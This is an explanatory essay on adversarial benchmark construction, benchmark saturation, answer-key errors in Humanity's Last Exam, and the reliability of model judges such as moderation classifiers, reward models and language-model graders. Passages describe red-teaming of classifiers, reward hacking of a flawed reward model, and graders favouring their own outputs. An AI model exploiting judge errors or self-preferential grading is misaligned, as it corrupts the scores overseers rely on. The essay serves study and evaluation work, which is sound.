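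A run's resemblance to the theoretical worst case predicted its final error better. In that case, the vote misclassifies exactly the examples on which early classifiers share errors. CIFAR-10 runs that were closer to this pattern after four rounds tended to have higher final error, with a correlation of 0.46. On SNLI, the correlation after six rounds was 0.68. Shared errors therefore seem to be part of the explanation, but on CIFAR-10 this measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between runs.

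The networks were also tiny, with 40,000 adjustable parameters for the photographs and 120,000 for the sentences. The photograph network got only 73 percent of its training photographs right. Larger networks might level off much later.

### How well the assumptions fit real rounds

The least realistic assumption is that every classifier does equally well on its training mixture, however hard that mixture becomes. With ε = 0.01, this assumption means the second classifier can repeat at most 2 percent of the first one's errors. In Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa still got 46 percent of the test items wrong after training on examples from all three rounds. The guarantee for three rounds no longer applies when classifiers repeat that many known errors.

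Real writers find the errors they can think of and repeat tricks that work, so they don't return a random sample of a model's errors. Shirali and colleagues argued that assuming perfect searchers makes their negative results stronger, since progress can stall even with ideal help. That is mostly right, but a real writer, unlike an idealized one, could notice the same error in every round and submit many variations of it. The next classifier would then probably have to learn to avoid that error.

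The starting data also rarely match the target distribution. Shirali and colleagues measured this mismatch by d, the most that any two classifiers' rate of disagreement can differ between the starting data and the target distribution. The mismatch adds 8εd to the limit for three rounds. With ε = 0.01 and d = 0.1, the limit rises from 0.0011 to 0.0091. This is still far below the first classifier's limit of ε + d, or 0.11, so finding errors can be especially useful when the starting data are poor.

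Most projects use only the latest model rather than a vote. In the idealized loop, the starting data make up only a twentieth of the 20th classifier's training data, so with ε = 0.01 it could get 20 percent of them wrong. An obvious remedy is to keep more of the original data. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), which studies automatic selection of adversarial examples, reports substantial improvements from mixing in a moderate amount of original data during retraining.

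The theory keeps ε fixed, but real projects can switch to a better model. If ε falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, ε² becomes 25 times smaller. A loop that has stalled with one generation of models may therefore progress again with the next.

### What longer experiments add

The 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues is not a counterexample to the theorems, which concern a vote, because it retrained a single model on ten passages. Adversarial data did overtake ordinary data only after the first four rounds, but the experiment also stopped at 20 rounds because scores on the validation data had begun to level off.

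The theory doesn't explain that leveling off. The final model got 15.6 percent of the test examples wrong. If we use that figure as a rough value for ε, the lower limit of ε²/8 is 0.3 percent and the upper limit of 11ε² is 27 percent, so almost any result would fit between them. There was little sign of forgetting either, since the model did about as well on MultiNLI after 20 rounds as it had at the start.

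A smaller project on German hate speech shows why later rounds can seem less useful. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) describes four rounds, each with a different method. In the first, people wrote their own examples. In the second, they checked examples machine-translated from English, and in the third, they checked newspaper sentences that the model had wrongly flagged. In the last, they edited difficult examples to reverse their labels.

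Together, the four rounds raised the model's F1 score by 18 to 20 points on the project's own test set and on HateCheck, a separate set of test cases. Earlier rounds contributed more than later ones. But the rounds differed in size, so the researchers also trained models on 800 examples from each round separately. Examples from rounds 1 and 4 helped more than those from rounds 2 and 3, so the examples did not become steadily less useful over the rounds.

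Mixing the rounds helped most. On HateCheck, 800 examples from all four rounds raised accuracy by 9.8 points, compared with 2.8 points for 800 examples from round 1. About three quarters of the examples in round 2 were hate speech, and adding 800 examples from that round alone cut accuracy on neutral statements about protected groups from 36 to 4 percent. With the full data from all four rounds, accuracy on those statements was 94 percent.

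## Do benchmarks built this way last longer?

How long a benchmark stays useful depends on where scores start and how fast they rise. Adversarial selection ensures that scores start low, because it keeps examples that current models get wrong, but they can still rise quickly. Suppose the best score on one test starts at 10 percent and rises 4 points a month, while the best score on another starts at 50 percent and rises 1 point a month. The first test reaches 90 percent after 20 months and the second after 40, even though the first looked much harder when it was released.

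Some of the early rise in scores requires no progress in the models. When Bartolo and his co-workers retrained BERT on the same data, the new copies correctly answered about a fifth of the questions on which the original had scored zero. A model with different weaknesses can gain more than that without being better overall.

SuperGLUE is an early example of a benchmark that was hard at first but soon saturated. According to Bowman and Dahl, its organizers asked researchers to submit language tasks in 2019, then had to reject most of them because BERT already did at least as well as a majority vote of crowdworkers. They kept eight tasks on which BERT did badly, so they also selected by model failure, but chose whole tasks instead of single examples. By 2021, models had effectively saturated all eight.

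### The case for new rounds

Kiela and colleagues suggested that adversarial datasets might last longer than ordinary ones, but their main argument didn't depend on it. They expected every round to saturate eventually and planned to collect another when it did.

Kiela and colleagues wrote that the main obstacle to getting researchers to adopt the method is probably that results can't be compared if the test keeps changing. They argued that the field already copes with this problem. WMT, a yearly machine translation contest, uses new texts each time, and researchers accept that a score from 2016 is not comparable with one from 2014.

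The comparison with WMT is limited because WMT's organizers don't choose texts based on whether last year's best system mistranslated them. In adversarial collection, the difficulty of a new round depends on how good the target model is, so the best score could stay near 45 percent for ten rounds while models improved enormously. The only way to see the improvement is to run the same models on several rounds. Kiela and colleagues planned for this by having researchers upload their models to Dynabench, which could then score new models on old rounds and, as long as somebody kept the old models running, old models on new rounds.

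Dynabench's hate speech project shows that this method can work. Analysts wrote examples over four rounds, and the researchers retrained the model after each round. In the preliminary results, target models did worse on data from later rounds, so the examples were getting harder. The later models were still the most accurate on data from every round, and analysts fooled them less often. The last model also scored 94 percent on HateCheck, beating the models originally tested on it.

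### Adversarial NLI after 2020

In 2020, GPT-3 scored barely above chance on Adversarial NLI, and RoBERTa scored below 50 percent on the last two rounds even after being trained on the dataset.

Five years later, Stacey and his co-workers evaluated GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, on six difficult tests, three of which were the Adversarial NLI rounds. Before fine-tuning, it averaged 64.8 percent. If it scored close to that average on Adversarial NLI, the rounds still left some room for improvement in 2025, so they had lasted a long time compared with GLUE. Larger models probably had less room to improve.

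How much room for improvement is left depends on how well a person would do. The verifiers of the development and test examples chose the writer's label 84 to 86 percent of the time. This slightly overestimates how often a new reader would choose it, since every one of those examples had passed verification. A model at 65 percent is therefore about 20 points below a typical person, and label variation alone can't explain that gap. If a model scored 85 percent, most of its remaining "errors" could be cases on which people also disagree.

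Telling clear examples from ambiguous ones would require many new labels for each example, as ChaosNLI collected for SNLI and MultiNLI. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues for also identifying why people disagree, especially when the text is ambiguous. A model's score on the clear examples would then be more informative, and a "wrong" answer to an ambiguous one would no longer count as a failure to understand.

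New rounds have had little influence on how researchers use Adversarial NLI. Many have treated it as a static benchmark, although it was designed to keep changing. Dynabench began collecting a fourth round soon after its launch, but Stacey and colleagues still tested on the original three in 2025. Akhtar and colleagues, who included the benchmark in their 2026 study of saturation, also cite the paper that introduced those three rounds.

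### Why small improvements near the ceiling are hard to detect

Even a reliable test loses much of its value as scores approach 100 percent. Bowman and Dahl compared an improvement from 80 to 81 percent with one from 98 to 98.1 percent. Each removes 5 percent of a model's errors, but they wrote that reliably detecting the second improvement takes about a hundred times as much test data.

The number of questions needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size. If everything else stays the same, a gap one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many questions to detect.

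Everything else doesn't quite stay the same, though, because scores near 100 percent also vary less by chance. For two models tested on separate sets of n questions, the usual formula is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' true accuracies. The factor of 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. For 80 and 81 percent, n is about 25,000. For 98 and 98.1 percent it is about 300,000, which is 12 times as many.

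Researchers normally give both models the same questions, which reduces the noise considerably. Bowman and Dahl thought a few thousand questions would then be enough to detect a 1-point gap at around 80 percent accuracy. With shared questions, the factor depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. It would reach 100 only if this happened as often for the two very accurate models as for the two weaker ones, which is unlikely. A factor of about ten seems more realistic.

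Bowman and Dahl estimated that 500,000 inference examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour, even if people worked quickly and very few examples had to be thrown away. They concluded that benchmarks need to be much larger, much harder or both.

Adversarial selection makes a test harder with little effort, so it addresses this problem. But a test can be too hard to be informative. If every model scores close to chance, the differences between them are mostly noise, as happened when Phang and colleagues filtered MultiNLI with their strongest model.

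### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks and gave each a saturation index between 0 and 1. The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise in their scores. If s₁ and s₅ are those two scores and n is the number of questions, the calculation is

noise = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n},

R = (s₁ − s₅) / noise,

index = e^(−R²).

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the best model scored 99.2 percent and the fifth-best 98.2 percent. The noise is 0.034, so R is 0.010/0.034, or about 0.30, and the index is 0.92. An index near 1 means the leading models' scores are too close together to rank the models.

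The formula divides by √n, where an ordinary calculation would divide by n. Akhtar and colleagues chose this because they were comparing tests with anywhere from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands of items, and they didn't want the largest ones to dominate. MATH-500 therefore counts as if it had 22 questions, and a test with 2,500 counts as if it had 50.

This choice has a large effect. The table shows the five benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues discuss in detail, with their index and a recalculation that uses the full number of questions:

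| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth model, in points | Published index | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

With the full number of questions, luck could easily explain the gap between the first and fifth models on LiveBench and MATH-500, but not on the other three. The order of the five benchmarks is the same either way. Akhtar and colleagues found that the order was also similar across all 60 benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions of the index, but only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, such as "high" or "moderate". Their ranking is therefore more trustworthy than their headline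 result that 29 of the 60 had an index of at least 0.7.

Akhtar and colleagues define a saturated benchmark as one where the top models score close together and near the ceiling, but their index also leaves out the second condition. They call a benchmark that meets only the first condition stagnated. LiveBench has the highest index in the table even though its best models score only about 79 percent. If the top five models scored between 33 and 35 percent on a new adversarial test with 1,200 items and three labels, which is about chance, the test would have an index of 0.97 and look fully saturated at release.

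### Which design choices helped

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of the index in Akhtar and colleagues' analysis. The index was high for 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old and 55 percent of those over five years old, although a trend this small could be due to chance. Larger tests had lower values, partly because the formula gives a lower index for the same gap when a larger n reduces the noise.

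Several popular precautions made no detectable difference. Benchmarks with secret questions had about the same index as public ones, but only four of the 60 were secret, so this is weak evidence. The index was also similar whether models chose from a list of answers or wrote their own. Multilingual tests seemed to hold up better than English ones, but they were more than a year younger on average.

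Benchmarks created by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues cited ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as one that had stayed unsaturated for years. This may not last, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives scores of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a later version, and 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, another benchmark in the study.

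The study did not test whether adversarial construction makes benchmarks last longer. Akhtar and colleagues recorded whether experts, crowdworkers or programs had created each benchmark, but not whether anyone had selected questions that models got wrong. They recommended adversarial collection as one way to extend a benchmark's life and named Dynabench as an example, although it wasn't one of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Those 60 include several adversarially built tests, such as Adversarial NLI, DROP, WinoGrande and Humanity's Last Exam, so somebody could use the data to compare them with the others. The comparison would have to allow for age, test size and the effort that went into writing the questions.

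The results for LiveBench and LiveCodeBench are more directly relevant. Their organizers regularly add new questions so that models can't have memorized the answers, yet both benchmarks have a high index. New questions prevent memorization, but if they are about as hard as the old ones, they don't separate the best models. A new adversarial round is also supposed to be harder, because its writers work against a stronger model.

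### Getting more from the same questions

Examining the answers to existing tests more closely may take less work than writing harder questions. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with saturated tests. If eight models all solve a programming problem, they usually get the same score, even though one program may handle unusual inputs better than another.

Their method is a knockout tournament. A language model first sorts the eight answers roughly by quality, so that the strongest ones don't meet too early. It then compares answers in pairs, using fixed principles and a checklist, and the better answer advances. Between rounds, another step makes the checklist more specific. For one programming problem, the model initially used the checklist only to check whether an answer handled details that the tests didn't cover. In later rounds it checked, for example, whether the program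 rejected 3.0 when it should accept only integers.

Chen and colleagues applied this tournament to answers from eight models on each of four saturated benchmarks, and compared the resulting rankings with those from judging every pair. The rank correlations were between 0.83 and 1.00, and the same model came first each time. The tournament took about 12 language model calls per question, compared with 28 for judging every pair. On one programming benchmark, it cut the estimated cost from $174 to $59.

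This shows that the shortcut reproduces the full comparison, but a language model judged the full comparison too, and nobody checked whether people would rank the models the same way. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the full comparison had a correlation of −0.57 with the original ranking by accuracy, so models that ranked high in one tended to rank low in the other. The original ranking may have been mostly noise, since the scores were so close. But the judge may also have rewarded something other than correct answers, such as clearer explanations. The tournament can separate models on a saturated test, though not necessarily by the ability the test was meant to measure.

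### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in early 2025, is the best-known recent relative of dynamic adversarial benchmarking. Scale Labs describes it as a response to benchmark saturation, designed to be the last academic exam of its kind for AI. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool.

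Experts then reviewed the questions that leading models had failed. In April 2025, Phan and colleagues settled on a set of 2,500 after removing errors that members of the public were rewarded for finding. They also looked for questions that a model got right only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. They replaced some of the removed questions with others from a reserve.

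The first scores were very low. The University of Sydney (2026) lists 2.7 percent for GPT-4o, 4.1 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8 percent for o1, which was OpenAI's most powerful model at the time. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. If each of these has five options, guessing at random on them alone would give a score of almost 5 percent on the whole test. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than that, which makes sense only because the organizers had removed the questions that such models got right, including by lucky guesses.

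Scores then rose quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a 30-point gain in one year and notes that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate in months. In April 2026, Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview listed 56.8 percent without tools and 64.7 percent with web search and code execution. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the independent ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* with 61.4 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 59.1 percent.

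The best score without tools therefore rose by about 49 points in the 15 months to April 2026, but by fewer than 5 in the next six months. The figures come from different testers, so the slowdown may be a little smaller or larger than it looks. The remaining questions may be harder. Many of them may also have wrong answers in the key, in which case better models won't score much higher.

The top two models in October were also too close to rank with confidence. Their scores differed by 2.3 points, and at scores around 60 percent on 2,500 questions, a gap of less than about 2.7 points could easily be luck. Akhtar and colleagues calculated their index of 0.22 from an earlier group of models, whose scores were much more spread out.

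### Errors in the answer key

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions and suggested in July 2025 that around 30 percent of the answers could be wrong. Phan and colleagues partly replicated this finding and said they hoped to begin revising the benchmark continuously.

The largest audit is *HLE-Verified*, by a team at Alibaba, which also develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several models attempted every question eight times, which helped to find the questions where their answers differed most from the answer key. The team's own experts then made the final decision.

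Only 668 of the 2,500 questions, or 27 percent, passed unchanged. For another 1,143, two groups of experts independently proposed repairs, and the team chose one or combined them without changing what the question was meant to test. The remaining 689 were too uncertain to approve. Some needed a specialist the team didn't have, and others involved disputes the experts couldn't resolve.

The 73 percent includes questions where the repair concerned the wording or the worked solution, and uncertain questions that may be fine, so it is not the share of wrong answers. The rise in the models' scores after the repairs gives a better estimate. Scores rose 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on questions with a faulty problem or answer. If those questions produced nearly all of the overall gain, they made up about a quarter of the questions scored, which is close to FutureHouse's estimate for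 chemistry and biology.

This estimate may be biased because the team used models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so the corrected answers may match models' answers slightly too often. Experts made the final decisions, which should limit the bias but not remove it.

If a quarter of the questions are faulty, a model that always answered correctly would score only about 75 percent against the original key, or slightly more if it happened to match the key on some faulty questions. A score of 61 percent is then much closer to the ceiling than it appears. Akhtar and colleagues describe a similar problem with SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working programs.

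Faulty answers also affect the benchmark's measurements of confidence. Phan and colleagues reported that models were often confident in wrong answers. The *HLE-Verified* team found that models' confidence was strongly related to whether a question had an error in its problem or answer. Some of the apparent overconfidence probably came from models being marked wrong for correct answers, or for reasonable answers to badly written questions.

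### One filter or repeated rounds

Humanity's Last Exam resembles a single round of dynamic adversarial collection. Its filtering used the leading models of early 2025 or before, and the questions stayed the same when stronger models appeared. Scores therefore start low, but the benchmark gets easier for newer models, like any other fixed test.

Keeping the same questions makes progress easy to see. The rise from 8 to 61 percent means that models can now answer over half of a set of questions, nearly all of which they once got wrong. If the organizers had replaced the questions every six months with new ones that the latest models failed, the best score would have stayed low.

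Keeping only the questions that the best current model fails would be the simplest way to make the test hard again, but it would work badly because many of those questions may be faulty. Claude Opus 5.5 misses about 965 of the 2,500 questions. If 625 questions are faulty and it misses 80 percent of those, faulty questions account for 500 of the 965, or slightly more than half. The new test would look very difficult, but no amount of progress would produce a high score on it. A useful second round needs new questions, with answers checked more carefully than in the first round.

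So far, the changes to Humanity's Last Exam have mostly aimed at improving the existing questions. Its organizers launched HLE-Rolling, a version they regularly update in response to community feedback. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes another version, HLE-Diamond, as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. HLE-Diamond now makes up 10 percent of Artificial Analysis' overall index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Removing bad questions raises the score that a perfect model could reach, so the test can stay useful for longer. But a smaller test makes close scores harder to tell apart. With 1,000 questions, two models that score around 60 percent have to be about 4.3 points apart before luck becomes an unlikely explanation.

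Correcting a question differs from collecting a new adversarial round because nobody has to show that current models fail the corrected version. Some corrections make a test easier, as the higher scores on *HLE-Verified* show. In a true second round, experts would write new questions against the latest models. Retraining those models on the first round's questions, as in Adversarial NLI, would make them harder to fool.

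It would also be expensive. The prize pool alone came to $200 for each of the 2,500 final questions, compared with about $1 for writing and verifying an example in Adversarial NLI. Experts would have to find errors in much stronger models, and other experts would have to confirm them. Confirming errors is already difficult in theoretical physics, where several of GPT-6 Astra's apparent failures in *TheoPhysEval* turned out to be the experts' own mistakes.

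## What changes when the model's verdicts are used to grade or filter other models?

A model's mistakes affect other systems when it is used as a judge, whereas a wrong answer on a test only lowers its own score. Three kinds of model judge are in wide use. Moderation classifiers flag messages they judge unacceptable, and platforms or chatbots block them. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, which makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Language models also grade answers for benchmarks, often by choosing the better of two responses.

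### Why a judge's errors matter more

Suppose one in 1,000 of a system's answers is a bad one that the reward model scores above every good answer. If the system writes 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, instead of writing just one, its chance of returning one of these bad answers rises from 0.1 percent to 63 percent. Training on the reward model's scores can make such answers common, because each reward for a bad answer makes similar answers more likely.

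People who write examples to fool a judge find some of the errors that a model trained on the judge's scores could learn to exploit. They may miss others, because they try only what they can imagine, while training can reinforce any answer that scores well. The model can exploit only errors in which the judge overrates a bad answer. If the judge underrates a good answer, the model learns to avoid it, which makes the model worse but doesn't reward it for bad answers.

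The direction of the errors matters for measurement too. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model's verdicts on hate speech matched 86.4 percent of the human labels, but the model raised 748 false alarms and missed 270 hateful texts. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 12 percent more texts than people did. A study that used this judge to measure how often chatbots produce hate speech would overestimate the rate.

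### Rounds against moderation classifiers

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) had workers try to fool a classifier for offensive chat messages over three rounds. The first classifier was a BERT model trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers wrote messages that they considered unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance, and scored a point if the classifier marked a message as safe. They had two tries per point and could earn up to five points. From round 2 on, a message had to fool both the first classifier and the latest one.

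Each round produced 1,000 offensive messages. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then to 1.6. The added requirement to fool the original classifier explains little of the drop, because fewer than 1 percent of messages fooled the latest classifier but not the original.

Dinan and colleagues also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a model. About 18 percent of these ordinary messages contained profanity, compared with 1 to 3 percent in the adversarial rounds. On adversarial test messages, a classifier trained on the adversarial messages had an F1 score of 67.6 percent, and one trained on the ordinary messages scored 41.8 percent. On ordinary test messages, the first scored 83.7 percent and the second 88.0 percent.

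The adversarial rounds also led to more false alarms. On the Wikipedia comments, the classifier caught 86.1 percent of offensive messages, up from 81.5 percent, but 29 percent of its flags were false alarms, up from 15 percent. Workers had submitted only offensive messages that the classifier missed, never harmless ones that it flagged. The harmless training examples came from ordinary small talk, so the classifier probably learned little from them about when not to flag something.

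For another 3,000 examples, workers continued a conversation instead of writing a message from scratch. When one person mentioned a love of reading, a worker replied "reading the menu doesnt count", which is insulting only as a reply. The average score rose again to 2.89, even though workers faced the best classifier from the earlier rounds. The true figure may be higher, since 76.8 percent of the messages fooled both classifiers, which would normally give workers well over four points. The classifier had been given only single messages, and more rounds of those would not have revealed its weakness on replies that depend on context. A new classifier given the conversation scored 66.4 percent, compared with 59.0 without it.

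In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) dealt with false alarms more directly in Dynabench's four rounds on hate speech. Their 20 trained analysts produced 41,255 entries, about 54 percent of them hateful. The first target was a RoBERTa model trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 earlier datasets. From round 2 on, half the entries were made by slightly editing another entry to reverse its label. For example, replacing a minority group with "the local council" can turn hate speech into an ordinary complaint. A model that reacts only to the wording the two versions share will get one of them wrong.

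| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for original entries | Writers' own ideas | List of known difficulties | Real hateful content, rewritten | Real content about an assigned group |
| Target model's error rate | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Agreement among checkers (1 = complete, 0 = chance) | – | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The drop after round 1 partly reflects the new procedure, because writers made the edits without seeing the model's verdicts. But Vidgen and colleagues noted that writers also became more skilled, so the error rates may understate how much the models improved. On the round 4 test set, the average F1 score over the two labels was 60.9 percent for the first target model and 76.0 percent for the last.

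The checkers agreed with each other much less once writers began working from real content, which included more implicit hostility. So some of the later disagreements with the model are probably about labels that trained people also dispute.

Vidgen and colleagues also tested the models on HateCheck's 3,728 short cases. Accuracy rose from 60 percent for the first target to 95 percent for the last (94 according to Kiela and colleagues). The second target got 91 percent of the hateful cases right but only 67 percent of the harmless ones, a lower share than the first target got right. It had been trained on round 1's entries, 65 percent of which were hateful. After two more rounds, with balanced labels and edited pairs, the last target got 95 percent of the hateful cases and 93 percent of the harmless ones right. The edits probably helped, although the writers' sources and instructions also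 changed.

HateCheck wasn't a fully independent test, because the list of difficulties that writers used in round 2 covered some of the weaknesses it tests for. *Hatevolution* (2025), which reused the four models, warns that training on such rounds can make the mix of data unrealistic.

### Measuring reliability by the time it takes to find an error

If a judge rarely makes mistakes, a random sample may contain too few to measure. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, faced this problem in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They had a language model add one sentence to three-sentence story excerpts, and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. They treated every injury the classifier missed as a catastrophe, to imitate settings where a single failure could be disastrous.

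The researchers ran three rounds. Contractors first wrote examples unaided, then GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones, and finally contractors used an editing tool that suggested changes. For each adversarial example added to the training data, the researchers removed an ordinary one, so any benefit did not come from having more data.

They then tested the classifiers on 100,033 random continuations, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The classifier without adversarial training and the final classifier each missed two of these. At that rate, detecting even a halving of misses would take about 2.4 million continuations per classifier, by the usual formula for comparing two percentages on separate samples.

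The time contractors needed to find a missed injury was more informative. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes for the first classifier to 26 for the last. The researchers assigned contractors to classifiers at random each day without telling them which one they had. Other people checked each case under the same rule as in Adversarial NLI. In a smaller experiment without the tool, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes, though the second figure could be anywhere from 31 to 67.

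These times depend on who is searching as well as on the classifier. The tool alone cut the time needed to find one of the final classifier's errors by about 40 percent. Contractors also tended to submit borderline cases, while the researchers, using the same tool with different strategies, found more blatant injuries. An automated search could try far more examples in 26 minutes than a person can. The doubling in search time is good evidence that the classifier improved, but not that it is reliable enough for a setting where even one failure is unacceptable.

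False alarms mattered little for this filter. It rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, yet people liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, because the language model could write another sentence. The same error rate would make a moderation classifier useless, because it would block a quarter of people's harmless messages.

### Benchmarks for reward models and graders

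Researchers have mostly tested reward models and language-model graders on fixed benchmarks. Two of the best known, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, contain difficult cases, but people did not write them to fool a particular reward model or grader.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery (2024) defined the better response as the objectively correct one. Human preference votes would have been a poor reference, because people may prefer a well-written wrong answer. They took questions on knowledge, reasoning, math and coding from existing datasets and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. The set has 350 pairs, and judges see each in both orders, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). As a judge, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing.

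*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used new prompts from people, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The format explains part of the drop. The original RewardBench has two responses per prompt, but most of the 1,865 cases in RewardBench 2 have one good response and three bad ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). If a model prefers the good response to any single bad one 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it ranks the good response above all three only 73 percent of the time.

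A reward model's benchmark score matters only if it predicts how well training with that model works. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results in training. This could be because training exposes errors that the benchmark doesn't contain, though other differences between the models could also explain it. Malik and colleagues reported a strong positive relation between RewardBench 2 scores and training results.

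Recent language-model judges still often disagree with reference labels. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. On average, the judges chose the response favored by the label 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In 11 of the datasets, the labels record the preferences of people or other models, so a judge that disagrees with those labels is not necessarily wrong.

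### How often people agree on the better response

People's votes on chatbot responses can be inconsistent, as they were for MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots. Raters compared responses from two of six chatbots at a time and chose a winner or declared a tie. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) converted the votes into 6,710 labels for 960 responses, counting a win as "correct", a tie as "partial" and a loss as "incorrect". Two raters gave the same response the same label only 53.0 percent of the time, and all raters agreed on 16.6 percent of the responses.

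At that level of agreement, one person's vote is weak evidence that a judge is wrong. If 62 percent of people prefer one of two responses, two people chosen at random agree 53 percent of the time. A judge that always picked the more popular response would disagree with 38 percent of the votes. A majority of seven voters, about the average number of labels per response in MT-Bench, would prefer the less popular response a quarter of the time.

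However, the 53 percent figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, because Bonagiri and colleagues' conversion does not appear to account for which response each one was compared with. A mediocre response may beat a weak chatbot's response and lose to GPT-4's, so two raters who each saw one of these pairs would give it opposite labels even if they agreed about all three responses.

They classified only 8.23 percent of the responses as highly ambiguous. Their method estimates each rater's reliability and then infers the most likely quality of each response. It assumes that every response has one true quality level, so it tends to attribute disagreement to the raters. The low percentage therefore doesn't prove that people would agree on the other 92 percent if they were more careful.

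Noisy votes can still rank systems well. Bonagiri and colleagues got the same ranking of the six chatbots from majority votes as from their own method. Raters also agree much more on some tasks than on others. In ConvAbuse, a dataset of abusive messages to chatbots, two raters gave the same label 84.4 percent of the time, so a majority label that contradicts a judge there is better evidence that the judge is wrong.

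### Are people really less reliable than the judge?

When people disagree this much, a model can appear a better judge than they are. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), raters and GPT-4 assessed how well programmers' notes explained the reasons for changes to code. On notes that people disputed, GPT-4's agreement with the raters' median score was 0.63, on the same scale as in the table above, while the raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40.

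The comparison is unfair because a median smooths out individual quirks, which makes it easier to agree with than a single person. When He and colleagues compared each rater with the median of the others, agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining advantage could be due to chance. When they put a person in the judge's place for disputed code summaries, the person had an apparent lead as large as GPT-4-turbo's. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 also scored below the human baseline on most comparisons over whole benchmarks.

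Models can also be biased toward their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased, and sometimes more biased, than others. If a model with this bias graded its successor's answers during training, it might reward answers that resemble its own, including those with the same faults.

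### Better references than a single vote

A checkable answer is the best reference when one exists, as in JudgeBench. It settles whether a response is correct, but not whether the response is clear, tactful or useful. Answer keys can also be wrong, as *TheoPhysEval* showed for physics.

When only specialists can assess the answers, researchers can validate a judge against a small sample of expert grades before it grades the rest. For *PLawBench* (2026), three legal experts graded responses to at least a tenth of the questions in each area of law, and the researchers chose as judge the model whose scores followed the experts' most closely. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also compares five experts with each other. On whether a proposed law was valid, agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 after correction for chance, and the judge's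 agreement with their combined label was 0.82. The judge only equaled the lowest agreement between two experts, even though matching a combined label is easier than matching a single expert.

A panel of model judges is a poor substitute for experts. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with each other much more than three human annotators did, but their shared pattern of judgments did not match the humans'.

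Collecting several human labels per item can separate clear cases from disputed ones. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,500 samples, each with five independent human judgments, and detailed rules for borderline cases. Knowing which cases are clear can change the interpretation of a judge's disagreements with people. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge sorted chatbot claims into four categories by what happened to them after a user objected. On items where two people chose the same category, the judge matched them only 44.9 percent of the time, so many of its errors were on cases that people found clear. The overall agreement rate alone had suggested that the task was simply difficult, because the judge agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other.

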